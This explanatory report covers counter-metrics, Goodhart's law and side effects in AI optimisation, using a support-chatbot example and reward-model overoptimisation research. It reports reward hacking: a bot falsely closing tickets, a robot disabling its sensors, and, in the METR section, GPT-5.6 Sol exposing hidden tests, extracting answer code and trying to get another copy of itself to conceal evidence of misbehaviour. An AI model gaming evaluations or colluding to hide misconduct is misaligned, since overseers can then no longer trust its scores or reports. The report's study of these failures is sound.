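# Counter-metrics and unintended side effects when optimising AI systems

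## What counter-metrics are and what they are meant to catch

A counter-metric is a measurement that people watch alongside the number they are trying to improve, because improving that number might make something else worse. For example, a hospital that wants to send patients home sooner also counts how many come back, and a factory that cuts its stock also counts the orders it cannot fill. The practice matters for AI because, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, most current AI methods work by optimising a metric, and they do it very efficiently. Efficient optimisation tends to find unintended ways of raising the number, and it can cause harm that nobody is monitoring.

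### A support chatbot

An imaginary company sells accounting software and runs a chatbot on its help page. Each request opens a ticket, which stays open until the bot or a human agent closes it. The managers want to solve customers' problems with less staff time. This is the *goal*, which is what the people running the system want, whether or not anyone can measure it. No database records whether a customer's problem has been solved, so the managers measure the share of tickets closed without a human. This share is the *target*, the proxy metric that the company optimises in place of the goal.

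A proxy can differ greatly from the goal even before anyone optimises the proxy. Thomas and Uminsky describe how two researchers searched medical records for predictors of stroke and found that some of the best were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, got the right tests and received the billing code for stroke, rather than who had suffered one, so the model had mostly picked out people who use a lot of health care.

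The managers of the support desk suspect that closed tickets have a similar weakness, so they also count how many customers write again about the same problem within seven days. These repeat contacts are a *counter-metric*, which some companies call a guardrail metric. Before training starts, the managers agree to stop the launch if repeat contacts rise from 10% of tickets to more than 11%. The allowed rise of one percentage point is the *threshold*, the largest worsening of a counter-metric that they will accept.

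The bot runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. The company first fine-tunes the model, training it further on a narrower set of examples, in this case transcripts of tickets that good agents handled. Then it trains the model on a reward. The model writes replies, each reply gets a score, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score might be 1 when a ticket closes without a human and 0 otherwise, or it might come from a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict how human raters would grade a reply.

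How hard the company optimises matters as well as which metric it chooses. *Optimisation pressure* is how far the search for a higher score on the target metric moves the system from where it started. Choosing the better of two welcome messages applies very little pressure, while thousands of rounds of reward training can apply a great deal and may leave a bot that behaves quite unlike the one the managers first tried out. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes over-optimisation as taking a metric that can improve a system and pursuing it until further optimisation is useless or harmful.

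### Gaming and side effects

Suppose that after training the bot closes 70% of tickets by itself, up from 40%. Two quite different things may have gone wrong.

The bot may be closing tickets it has not solved. It might tell a customer that the login problem should now be fixed and close the ticket, even though the customer still cannot log in. Or it might make reaching a human so tedious that people give up. This is called *gaming*, which means raising the target in a way that does not serve the goal. The term does not imply intent. Training rewarded replies that ended in a closed ticket, so such replies became more common.

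Now suppose instead that every closed ticket is a solved problem, so the 70% is correct. The same model also answers questions that the 70% doesn't cover because they never open a ticket, such as how to enter sales tax on a foreign invoice, and the training has made those answers less accurate. This is a *side effect*: a change that optimising the target causes in an outcome the target does not measure.

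A counter-metric for gaming will usually miss a side effect, and vice versa. Tracking repeat contacts would let the company detect the falsely closed tickets but not the invoice problem, which would require a separate test of the bot's accuracy on accounting questions.

English hospitals produced both failures at once in the 2000s, when the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. According to research that Thomas and Uminsky summarise, some hospitals gamed the targets by keeping patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or by putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Some also cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency department, which may well have shortened the emergency queue but harmed people waiting for surgery. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed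 said that they had been. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, since patients can misremember, but a survey of this kind is a sensible counter-metric for gaming. It could not have picked up the cancelled operations, because it did not cover the patients who lost them.

Optimising a metric can cause side effects even when people pursue it honestly. Constable's management essay *Every Critical Metric Needs a Counter Metric* describes an engineering team told to deliver more work. The engineers meet the target honestly, but the product fills up with half-baked features and the team burns out.

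The two failures are sometimes hard to separate. Gaming can have side effects of its own, since a customer whose ticket the bot falsely closed may cancel the subscription. A bot that closes tickets by handing out refunds is gaming if the managers' goal included keeping costs down, but if they never thought about refunds, the refunds are more naturally called a side effect. People who have not spelled out their goal will find it hard to tell the two apart.

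### Goodhart's law

Most discussions of gaming start from an observation about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the quantity of money. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of adding up cash and deposits) whose link to national income, and hence to inflation, had been the most stable until then. By 1975 many of these links had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned web page that appears to reproduce his own encyclopedia entry, calls this remarkable, though it allows that the oil shock and the property boom might have weakened the links anyway.

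Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies his *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first reference to Goodhart's law. The first-person account in *Goodhart's law* describes the statement as a humorous throwaway, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

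Goodhart's law is a claim about inference from past data. When two quantities have moved together and someone uses one to control the other, they stop moving together. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the original pattern was real but depended on the institutions of the period that produced the data. Suppose that in a support desk's records from last year, a closed ticket nearly always went with a solved problem, because nobody had any reason to close one early. Rewarding closures gives staff a reason to close tickets before the problem is solved.

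The better-known wording comes from a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker, Parsons and Azevedo's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* connects the sentence with her remarks on examinations. Once everyone works towards a certain examination result, the result becomes a poorer guide to how students differ. Strathern was building on an earlier paraphrase by Keith Hoskin. Her version is broader than Goodhart's because it covers any measure, with or without a statistical relationship behind it, and it drops his "tend to". Read literally, it is too strong, because many targets do some good for a while. Manheim and Garrabrant's picture of a metric that helps until people overuse it fits the cases better.

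There is also a difference in what breaks. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, separates Goodhart's point from that of the social scientist Donald Campbell, who seems to have got there first. Campbell saw people exploiting the metrics by which others judged them. Goodhart saw predictions failing after a change of rules, which can happen with no exploitation at all. Both matter for AI, where, as Thomas and Uminsky observe, a measure is the target by definition: training a neural network just means adjusting it until some cost function falls. (Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures further, into several kinds with different mechanisms.)

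Neither wording covers side effects. The number of closed tickets could remain a perfect measure of solved problems while the answers about invoices got steadily worse, and this would neither contradict nor confirm Goodhart's law. The people who developed counter-metrics were often more worried about side effects like this.

### Where the practice comes from

Andrew Grove, an early employee and later chief executive of the chip maker Intel, gave an early, clear statement of the idea in *High Output Management* (1983). He compared working with indicators to riding a bicycle, where you tend to steer towards whatever you are looking at. A manager who starts measuring inventory carefully will drive it down, which is good until the firm can no longer meet a change in demand without running short (passage reproduced in part in Leadership Library's *High Output Management*). Grove advised pairing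 indicators "so that together both effect and counter-effect are measured" (quoted in *'High Output Management' by Andrew S. Grove*, 2016). The manager tracks shortages alongside inventory and stops cutting inventory when shortages rise.

In Grove's example, the inventory figure is accurate and the manager wanted lower inventory, so nobody is cheating. Grove's paired indicator guards against cutting inventory too far.

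Health care has a more formal version of counter-metrics, called balancing measures. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), which teaches hospitals how to run improvement projects, asks for them in *How to Improve* alongside two other types of measure. Outcome measures track how patients fare, and process measures track whether the steps of care happen as planned. Balancing measures show whether a change meant to improve one part of a system is causing new problems in other parts, according to the IHI definition that Toma and co-authors (2018) quote in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. For example, *Project Measures*, a guide from the London NHS trust ELFT, says that a team that shortens the time patients spend on a ventilator after surgery should check that doctors are not having to put the breathing tube back in more often.

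According to IHI's *Quality Improvement Project Measures Worksheet*, teams typically track one or two outcome measures, three to five process measures, and "sometimes" one or two balancing measures. So some teams don't check for harm elsewhere at all, even though their field has a name for the practice and a worksheet that covers it.

Internet companies do something similar in online experiments, where they show a new version of a page to a random share of users and the old version to the rest. An experimenter hoping for more purchases will also track measures such as loading time and crashes, and will hold the new version back if these get too much worse. People usually use the term "guardrail metrics" in this setting. Constable, who uses the term "counter-metric", holds that every numerical goal needs at least one. He wants managers to look both for ways to game the target and for side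 effects on things they might neglect in pursuing it.

AI researchers encountered the same two problems when designing learning machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) imagines a robot that cleans an office. If the robot is rewarded for finding no messes, it might disable its own vision. The paper calls this reward hacking, which is another name for gaming. If the robot is rewarded only for getting a job done, it might knock over a vase in its way because going around takes longer. The paper calls this a negative side effect. Because the reward covers one task and gives no weight to anything else in a large environment, even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh a major disruption. The paper also argues that such disruptions will be harmful on average, since the existing state of an environment such as an office may already reflect what the people in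 it prefer.

The side effect in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is a broken vase in the robot's surroundings, whereas the chatbot's bad answers about invoices come from a change in the model itself. This report uses "side effect" for both. The remedies also differ. Grove's manager watches the shortages and intervenes, while the robot's designer can subtract points for a broken vase, which makes keeping the vase intact part of what the robot optimises.

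### Risks that someone named, and risks that nobody did

A penalty for breaking the vase addresses only that side effect. Amodei and colleagues considered environments with many kinds of "vase", such as electrical sockets to short out or walls to damage, and doubted that it would be feasible "to identify and penalize every possible disruption". A list of counter-metrics has the same problem, and an outcome can be missing from it for two reasons.

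Suppose an agent at the accounting firm warns her manager before launch that the bot might close reports of stolen accounts as ordinary login trouble. The manager agrees that this could happen, but sorting those reports by hand would take a week, so the launch goes ahead without it. This is a *known but unmeasured risk*, a harm that someone had identified but no one was measuring when the firm decided to launch.

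Suppose that, after some months, the firm's engineers notice that they hear about software faults much later than they used to. When ten customers complained of the same problem in one morning, human agents would notice the pattern and tell someone. The bot gives each customer a workaround and closes the ticket. Detecting faults was in no agent's job description, and no one raised it before the launch. This is an *unknown unknown*, meaning a harm that no one involved had thought of.

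There are general reasons to expect some of these. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) states that any model of a complex real-world setting, whether handwritten or learned, will leave things out. The data scientist Chris Wiggins, whom Thomas and Uminsky quote, says that developers cannot foresee everything users will experience, so "we cannot know in advance what metrics will quantify these phenomena".

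The two kinds of risk are easy to confuse in hindsight, because the missing fault reports also look obvious once the engineers have worked out what happened. The difference is whether anyone had raised the risk before the decision. Someone had mentioned the stolen accounts in an email, and a week's work would have put them on the list. The managers could have reviewed every concern anyone had raised and still not have found the problem with the fault reports.

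## How a target can rise without the goal being served

Before the support desk's managers train a bot on the closure rate, they can ask how that rate might rise while customers' problems stay unsolved. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once, but it is useful to check a proposed target for each one separately because they require different counter-metrics.

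### Selecting for luck

The regressional mechanism is the mildest. Anyone who selects for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The simplest model of this is

M = G + error

where M is the target, G is the goal and the error is random noise.

Suppose the company uses a reward model to score the bot's replies. G is how much a reply helps the customer, and M is its score. The bot drafts a hundred replies to each question and sends the one with the highest score. That reply is probably more helpful than most, but the reward model has probably overrated it too, because a reply has the best chance of scoring highest when it is helpful and the model's error also raises its score.

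A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shows how much of a high score is luck. If G and the error are independent, follow normal distributions (bell curves) and average zero, then

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a reply that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. A manager who expected 4 will be disappointed. But selection still helps, since a reply that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3.

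Every imperfect target has this effect, so it is a reason to measure the shortfall rather than to reject a particular target. The managers could have people grade a random sample of the top-scoring replies and some from the middle of the range. The graders' mistakes need to be unrelated to the reward model's. A second reward model trained on the same ratings may well overrate the same replies.

A weak correlation among the top scorers can be misleading, however. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal distributions, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" because the expected value of G still rises. So if scores and grades hardly correlate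 within the top 1% of replies, that doesn't necessarily mean picking from the top 1% was a mistake. A better test is whether those replies have higher grades than the other replies.

### Rare, enormous errors

The reassuring result depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They become rare very fast in a normal distribution, but in a *heavy-tailed* distribution they do so more slowly than any exponential curve, so extreme values occasionally occur.

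An odd string of characters might make a reward model give a reply an extremely high score. Few replies would contain the string, but nearly all of the highest-scoring ones would, and they would be no more helpful than average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error in the score is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal value among replies scoring above a cut-off returns to the overall average as the cut-off rises. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without bound.

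El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how expected quality changes as selection gets stricter in several cases, all with independent errors. When quality has a ceiling and errors follow an exponential distribution, on the border between light and heavy tails, stricter selection raises expected quality and then has no further effect. When quality has a ceiling and errors follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, expected quality climbs, drops sharply and returns to the average of unselected replies. If both follow power laws, the result depends on which tail is heavier. The top scores are an excellent guide to quality when quality has the heavier tail, but can become negatively correlated with it when the error does.

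El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the power-law case with a ceiling to give a rough warning about how selective one can safely be. If target and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49% of candidates may already be counterproductive. At 0.99 the figure is 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures would be far too pessimistic for normal errors, but they show that a high correlation in last year's data is a poor guide to the top scores unless one also knows something about the tails.

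Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. Developers often penalise a model in training for moving away from its original behaviour, which they measure by *KL divergence*. This is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. Kwa and colleagues show that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a bot would answer normally in nearly every conversation and produce the odd string very rarely. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might never find this bot, but a small divergence can't rule it out.

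For the support desk, someone should therefore read the individual replies with the highest scores, because a counter-metric that averages over all conversations would barely change.

It isn't clear how often reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, but this raised scores only slightly. These results suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and both models are small by current standards.

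### Errors that depend on quality

Most of the results so far assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. This is implausible on a support desk, where a ticket closed without a solution is likely to be a hard one. The error in the closure rate is therefore largest where the service is worst.

Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the error to be correlated with the goal. For normal distributions, they find that the expected goal changes linearly with the target, with a slope of (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be larger when the goal is low. The slope is always positive if the goal varies more than the error, as they assume, but otherwise it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point on the target lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point, even though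 neither the goal nor the error has a heavy tail.

Dependence can also put a cap on the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model scores very good and very bad replies perfectly but makes large errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to overrated middling replies. (The paper gives the limit of expected quality as 0. Working it through gives 1, the top of the middling range, but either way quality stops improving, whereas with independent light-tailed errors it would have risen forever.)

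Combining dependence with heavy tails is worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the expected goal falls all the way to its minimum as the target rises, and, oddly, it falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct one in which the goal becomes infinitely bad. (Both papers use the word "strong" for their harmful cases, but in 2024 it meant a negative correlation among the top scorers and in 2025 it meant a goal that sinks to its minimum.)

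In the infinitely bad case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thickest for the worst outcomes. A team that checked only the average and spread of its reward model's errors for good, middling and bad replies would find nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the team would have to collect replies that people consider terrible and look for any that score extremely well.

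### Leaving the range that anyone has checked

The extremal mechanism begins when selection pushes the system into states unlike those in which people observed the link between target and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the link can then fail. The proxy may rest on a simplification that was accurate enough in the old range ("model insufficiency"), or the true relationship may be different in the new range ("change in regime").

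The chatbot could suffer from model insufficiency if longer replies solved more problems in the old transcripts. A reward model would then learn to favour length, and training would produce replies of two thousand words that no one reads. A change in regime could occur if the first 40% of tickets the bot closed were mostly password resets, where the customer knows at once whether the fix worked. To reach 70%, the bot would have to close tickets about tax, and customers may not discover for months that the advice was wrong.

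Most later work on this problem starts from an experiment by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who tested how hard one can optimise against a reward model before quality suffers. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those comparisons. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave its answers.

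They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Either way the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score R then followed these curves:

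- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

If independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall in α to the regressional mechanism and most of β to the extremal one. In their runs, β shrank as the proxy reward models got larger, which they read as greater robustness. Kwa and colleagues, who had found light tails in open reward models, think the gold score fell because the errors depend on quality. The two explanations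 are compatible, since answers far from the training data may be both worse and more overrated, but neither group tested its explanation directly.

The experiment used models from 2022, and a gold model stood in for human raters. The experiment leaves out any gap between what raters prefer and what people want, so it probably understates the problem.

Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape. Correcting the training objective for answer length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse,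 so penalising one known shortcut doesn't guarantee that the target is safe.

True quality can rise, fall and rise again as optimisation increases. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that rules this out under best-of-n. They claim that any bounded measure of quality must improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. That is too general. Suppose that replies are good if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of sending a good reply is then 40% with one draft, 61% with three, 5% with fifty and 99% with five thousand. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar double rise in numerical calculations with one heavy-tailed error distribution, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. A single peak is a reasonable first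 guess, but a team should measure quality at several levels of optimisation rather than infer the curve from two or three points.

The newest of these studies, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), examines how much optimisation a given amount of rating data can support. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. Its theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under the pure form of this law, the five-hundredfold increase in data would raise the gain by only about 40%. The formula fitted the results closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

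According to the same theory, the KL divergence one can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, this means very roughly that with ten times as many comparisons, one can choose among ten times as many drafts. Choosing among more than that risks over-optimising, and choosing among fewer wastes some of the data. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human raters, or with a model changed by training rather than one whose answers they filtered or reweighted.

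The main lesson of the extremal mechanism for choosing counter-metrics is to grade the trained bot's current replies. Grades for the original bot's replies, however many there are, describe a range that the trained bot has left. The managers therefore need fresh grades at intervals during training. They should also track simple features such as reply length and the mix of ticket types, because a large shift in either is a sign that the old evidence no longer applies.

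### Changing the number by another route

In the causal mechanism, someone acts to raise the target rather than picking the best of the existing options, and the action itself breaks the link with the goal. This can happen even if the people in charge understood the link perfectly before they acted. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a good model of wind speed, which may stop being accurate once there are enough windmills to slow the wind.

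They list three forms. In *metric manipulation*, someone sets the target directly. For example, if the support desk's software closes any ticket after fourteen days of silence, changing this to two days would raise the closure rate overnight. In an *intermediary intervention*, someone acts on a step between the goal and the target. For example, customers used to close a ticket by clicking a "solved" button once their problem was solved. If the bot now asks everyone to click the button before it will show the answer, the clicks no longer depend on whether the problem was solved.

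The third form is a *shared cause intervention*, where someone acts on a factor that drives both the target and the goal. Clear descriptions of a problem may help the bot solve it and also help tickets close quickly, so a template that requires every customer to write one could improve both. But if most of the old link between closing and solving came from the difference between clear and muddled tickets, the closure rate becomes a poorer guide to further improvement once every ticket is clear. Since this kind of intervention can do good at first, the right response is to re-examine the target after each big gain.

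A useful check is to list the steps that lead from a solved problem to a closed ticket and ask whether the bot, or anyone at the company, could cause each step without the one before it. The counter-metric should not depend on any step that can be caused this way. Phoning a sample of customers a week later to ask whether they can log in doesn't depend on the button or the timer. Counting "solved" clicks as a second measurement would be nearly worthless, because the same intervention inflates both numbers.

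### When someone else has a stake in the number

The adversarial mechanism needs a second party whose goals differ from those of the people who chose the target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, the other party already has its own aims and exploits the fact that someone will use the target to choose between options. A vendor that knows the company will choose between rival bots by their closure rate in a trial week can tune its bot to close tickets early that week. In the second, the incentive itself creates the problem. They call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A vendor paid per closed ticket might split each problem into three tickets.

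In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought that their models were not capable enough for adversarial strategies, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. Models now do things that at least look like adversarial strategies. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, could not settle on a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often.

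METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time humans would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, regardless of how long the model runs. METR counts it as cheating when a model does better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

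The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest of the three figures about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of them robust.

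None of the treatments is clearly right. Scoring a cheated task as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved it honestly, which nobody knows. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

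In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, copying out the expected answer is metric manipulation by a second party. It would also be a cobra effect if training had rewarded the model for passing tests by any means, but METR does not say whether it did. METR notes that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

Even without settling any of this, anyone who reports a score that a capable system could have gamed should also report how often people caught the system gaming it, and give the score under each way of treating those cases. The score is usable if the versions nearly agree. Here they differ by a factor of more than twenty, so the score can't support a decision that depends on which version is used.

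A count of detected cheating covers only what the evaluators noticed. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also pick up more worrying tendencies. But the incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

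## How optimisation worsens outcomes the target does not mention

Optimising for a target can have side effects even when the score is accurate, so checking the target more carefully won't reveal them. Improving the score may use up resources that other outcomes also need, such as staff time or users' attention. Training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, because the same parameters produce all of its answers.

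### A model of trade-offs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a mathematical model to study limited resources. A person cares about L features of the world, called attributes. Her utility, or how good she considers a state of the world, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. She can't have as much of everything as she likes, because a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so one can think of it as the amount of some limited resource that the state uses. Each attribute has a minimum value.

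The person acts through a robot and gives it a target that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the world gradually until the target reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum. The person wants everything in the target, and the robot measures it without error, so the model does not include gaming.

Theorem 1 applies to targets that are continuous and rise with each attribute they include. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the target will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise one in the target. That would increase the target, so the state would not be final.

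This isn't necessarily bad, since the floors might be high enough to be acceptable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it can become arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be *compact*, which here means that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit within the set. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete target and any u, however low, maximising the target eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough.

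Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states worth at least u, there is one with the highest target. From this state, the robot can still lower a missing attribute and raise the target further, if the floor allows. The states with the highest targets must therefore be worth less than u. This argument holds whichever optimisation method the robot uses.

The converse of the theorem also holds. If the condition fails, a robot could maximise some incomplete target without permanently lowering utility. Suppose utility is the sum of two attributes, and that sum can be at most 10. A robot could keep trading one attribute for the other forever, and utility would stay at 10. Trading becomes harmful only if later units of the favoured attribute add less value or use more of the resource than earlier ones.

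Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture both possibilities in what they call the *sensitivity* of an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

This is roughly the utility gained if the robot uses one more unit of the resource on that attribute. They prove that compactness holds under three conditions: utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute; each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero; and raising any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

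### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. To represent limits on users' attention and screen space, the model requires that the squares of the four values add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers build their target from ad revenue and engagement quality.

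Suppose the floors are all zero and the service starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being. The squares add up to exactly 100, so nothing can rise unless something else falls. If the optimiser raises revenue and engagement together and lets diversity and well-being fall together, the service passes through these states:

| Target (revenue + engagement) | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total utility |
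|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 12 | 6 | 3.74 | 19.5 |
| 14 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 14.14 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because utility is seven times as sensitive to revenue as to diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue adds far more than it takes away. Utility peaks at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal. Every gain on the target beyond that point makes the service worse overall.

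The side effect also grows faster as the target rises. From 2 to 10, each point gained on the target lowers diversity and well-being by a combined half a point. From 10 to 14, each point gained lowers them by two points, and over the last small step the rate is about fourteen. Utility doesn't fall below its starting value until the target is within about 1% of its maximum. A trial that stopped at a target of 10 would therefore show gains twice as large as the losses, and anyone who assumed that this ratio would hold would badly underestimate the damage from optimising harder.

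The designers might respond by adding diversity to the target. The service then ends near (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), worth 17.3. This is more than 14.1 and slightly more than the start, but less than 20, and well-being still falls to zero.

But suppose well-being counts triple. The starting value is then 1 + 1 + 7 + 21 = 30, while the final value is still 17.3 because no well-being is left. Optimising a target that covers three of the four things the designers care about has reduced the total value by over 40%. How much a longer list helps depends on how much the missing item matters, and the item that is hardest to measure may well matter most.

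(The sum of squares follows the model's rules only while all the numbers are zero or more. Pushing a negative number further down would use up more of the budget rather than free some. The example therefore illustrates Theorem 1, and the unlimited losses in Theorem 2 would need a different constraint and lower floors.)

### Where the trade-off model fits

The example assumed that the service was already using its whole budget. If it starts at (1, 1, 3, 3) instead, the squares add up to only 20. Revenue and engagement can then rise to 6.4 each without reducing diversity or well-being, and utility climbs from 8 to 18.8. After that, the trade-offs begin and utility falls to 14.1, which is still higher than at the start. A badly configured support bot may also have room to improve at everything. If its counter-metrics hold steady in the first months, the target may be harmless, or the bot may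 just have had room to improve without trade-offs.

The floors matter just as much. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 5, the optimiser would stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state available. With floors of 4 it would end at 19.7, which is nearly as good. Laws, contracts and professional standards create such floors. A threshold on a counter-metric is also a floor if people enforce it, but a company can set one only for an outcome it has thought of.

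In the model, attributes affect one another only by competing for the resource, but in practice raising one often makes another easier to raise. A bot that understands customers' messages better will probably do better at both closing tickets and answering questions about invoices. Users who feel well treated may also stay longer and see more adverts, so maximising revenue could protect their well-being up to a point. The model therefore overstates the harm to outcomes that improve together. The robot in the model also optimises to the very end. Companies usually stop earlier, but in the example utility starts to fall well before the end.

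Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore establish that large losses can occur even when the target is accurate and the optimiser works as specified. They don't show how often real systems meet the conditions for these losses. They also prove that some remedies work within the model, such as revising the target at regular intervals. The model gives anyone choosing counter-metrics a reason to ask what the improvement will use up. On the support desk, it might use up the time of the agents who check the bot's work, in which case the counter-metric should be how long customers wait on the phone.

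### A narrow change with broad effects

Fine-tuning can worsen outcomes that don't compete with the target for any obvious resource, so asking what the target uses up won't reveal every side effect. For example, training the support bot to close tickets can make its answers about foreign invoices worse, because fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for subjects absent from the training data.

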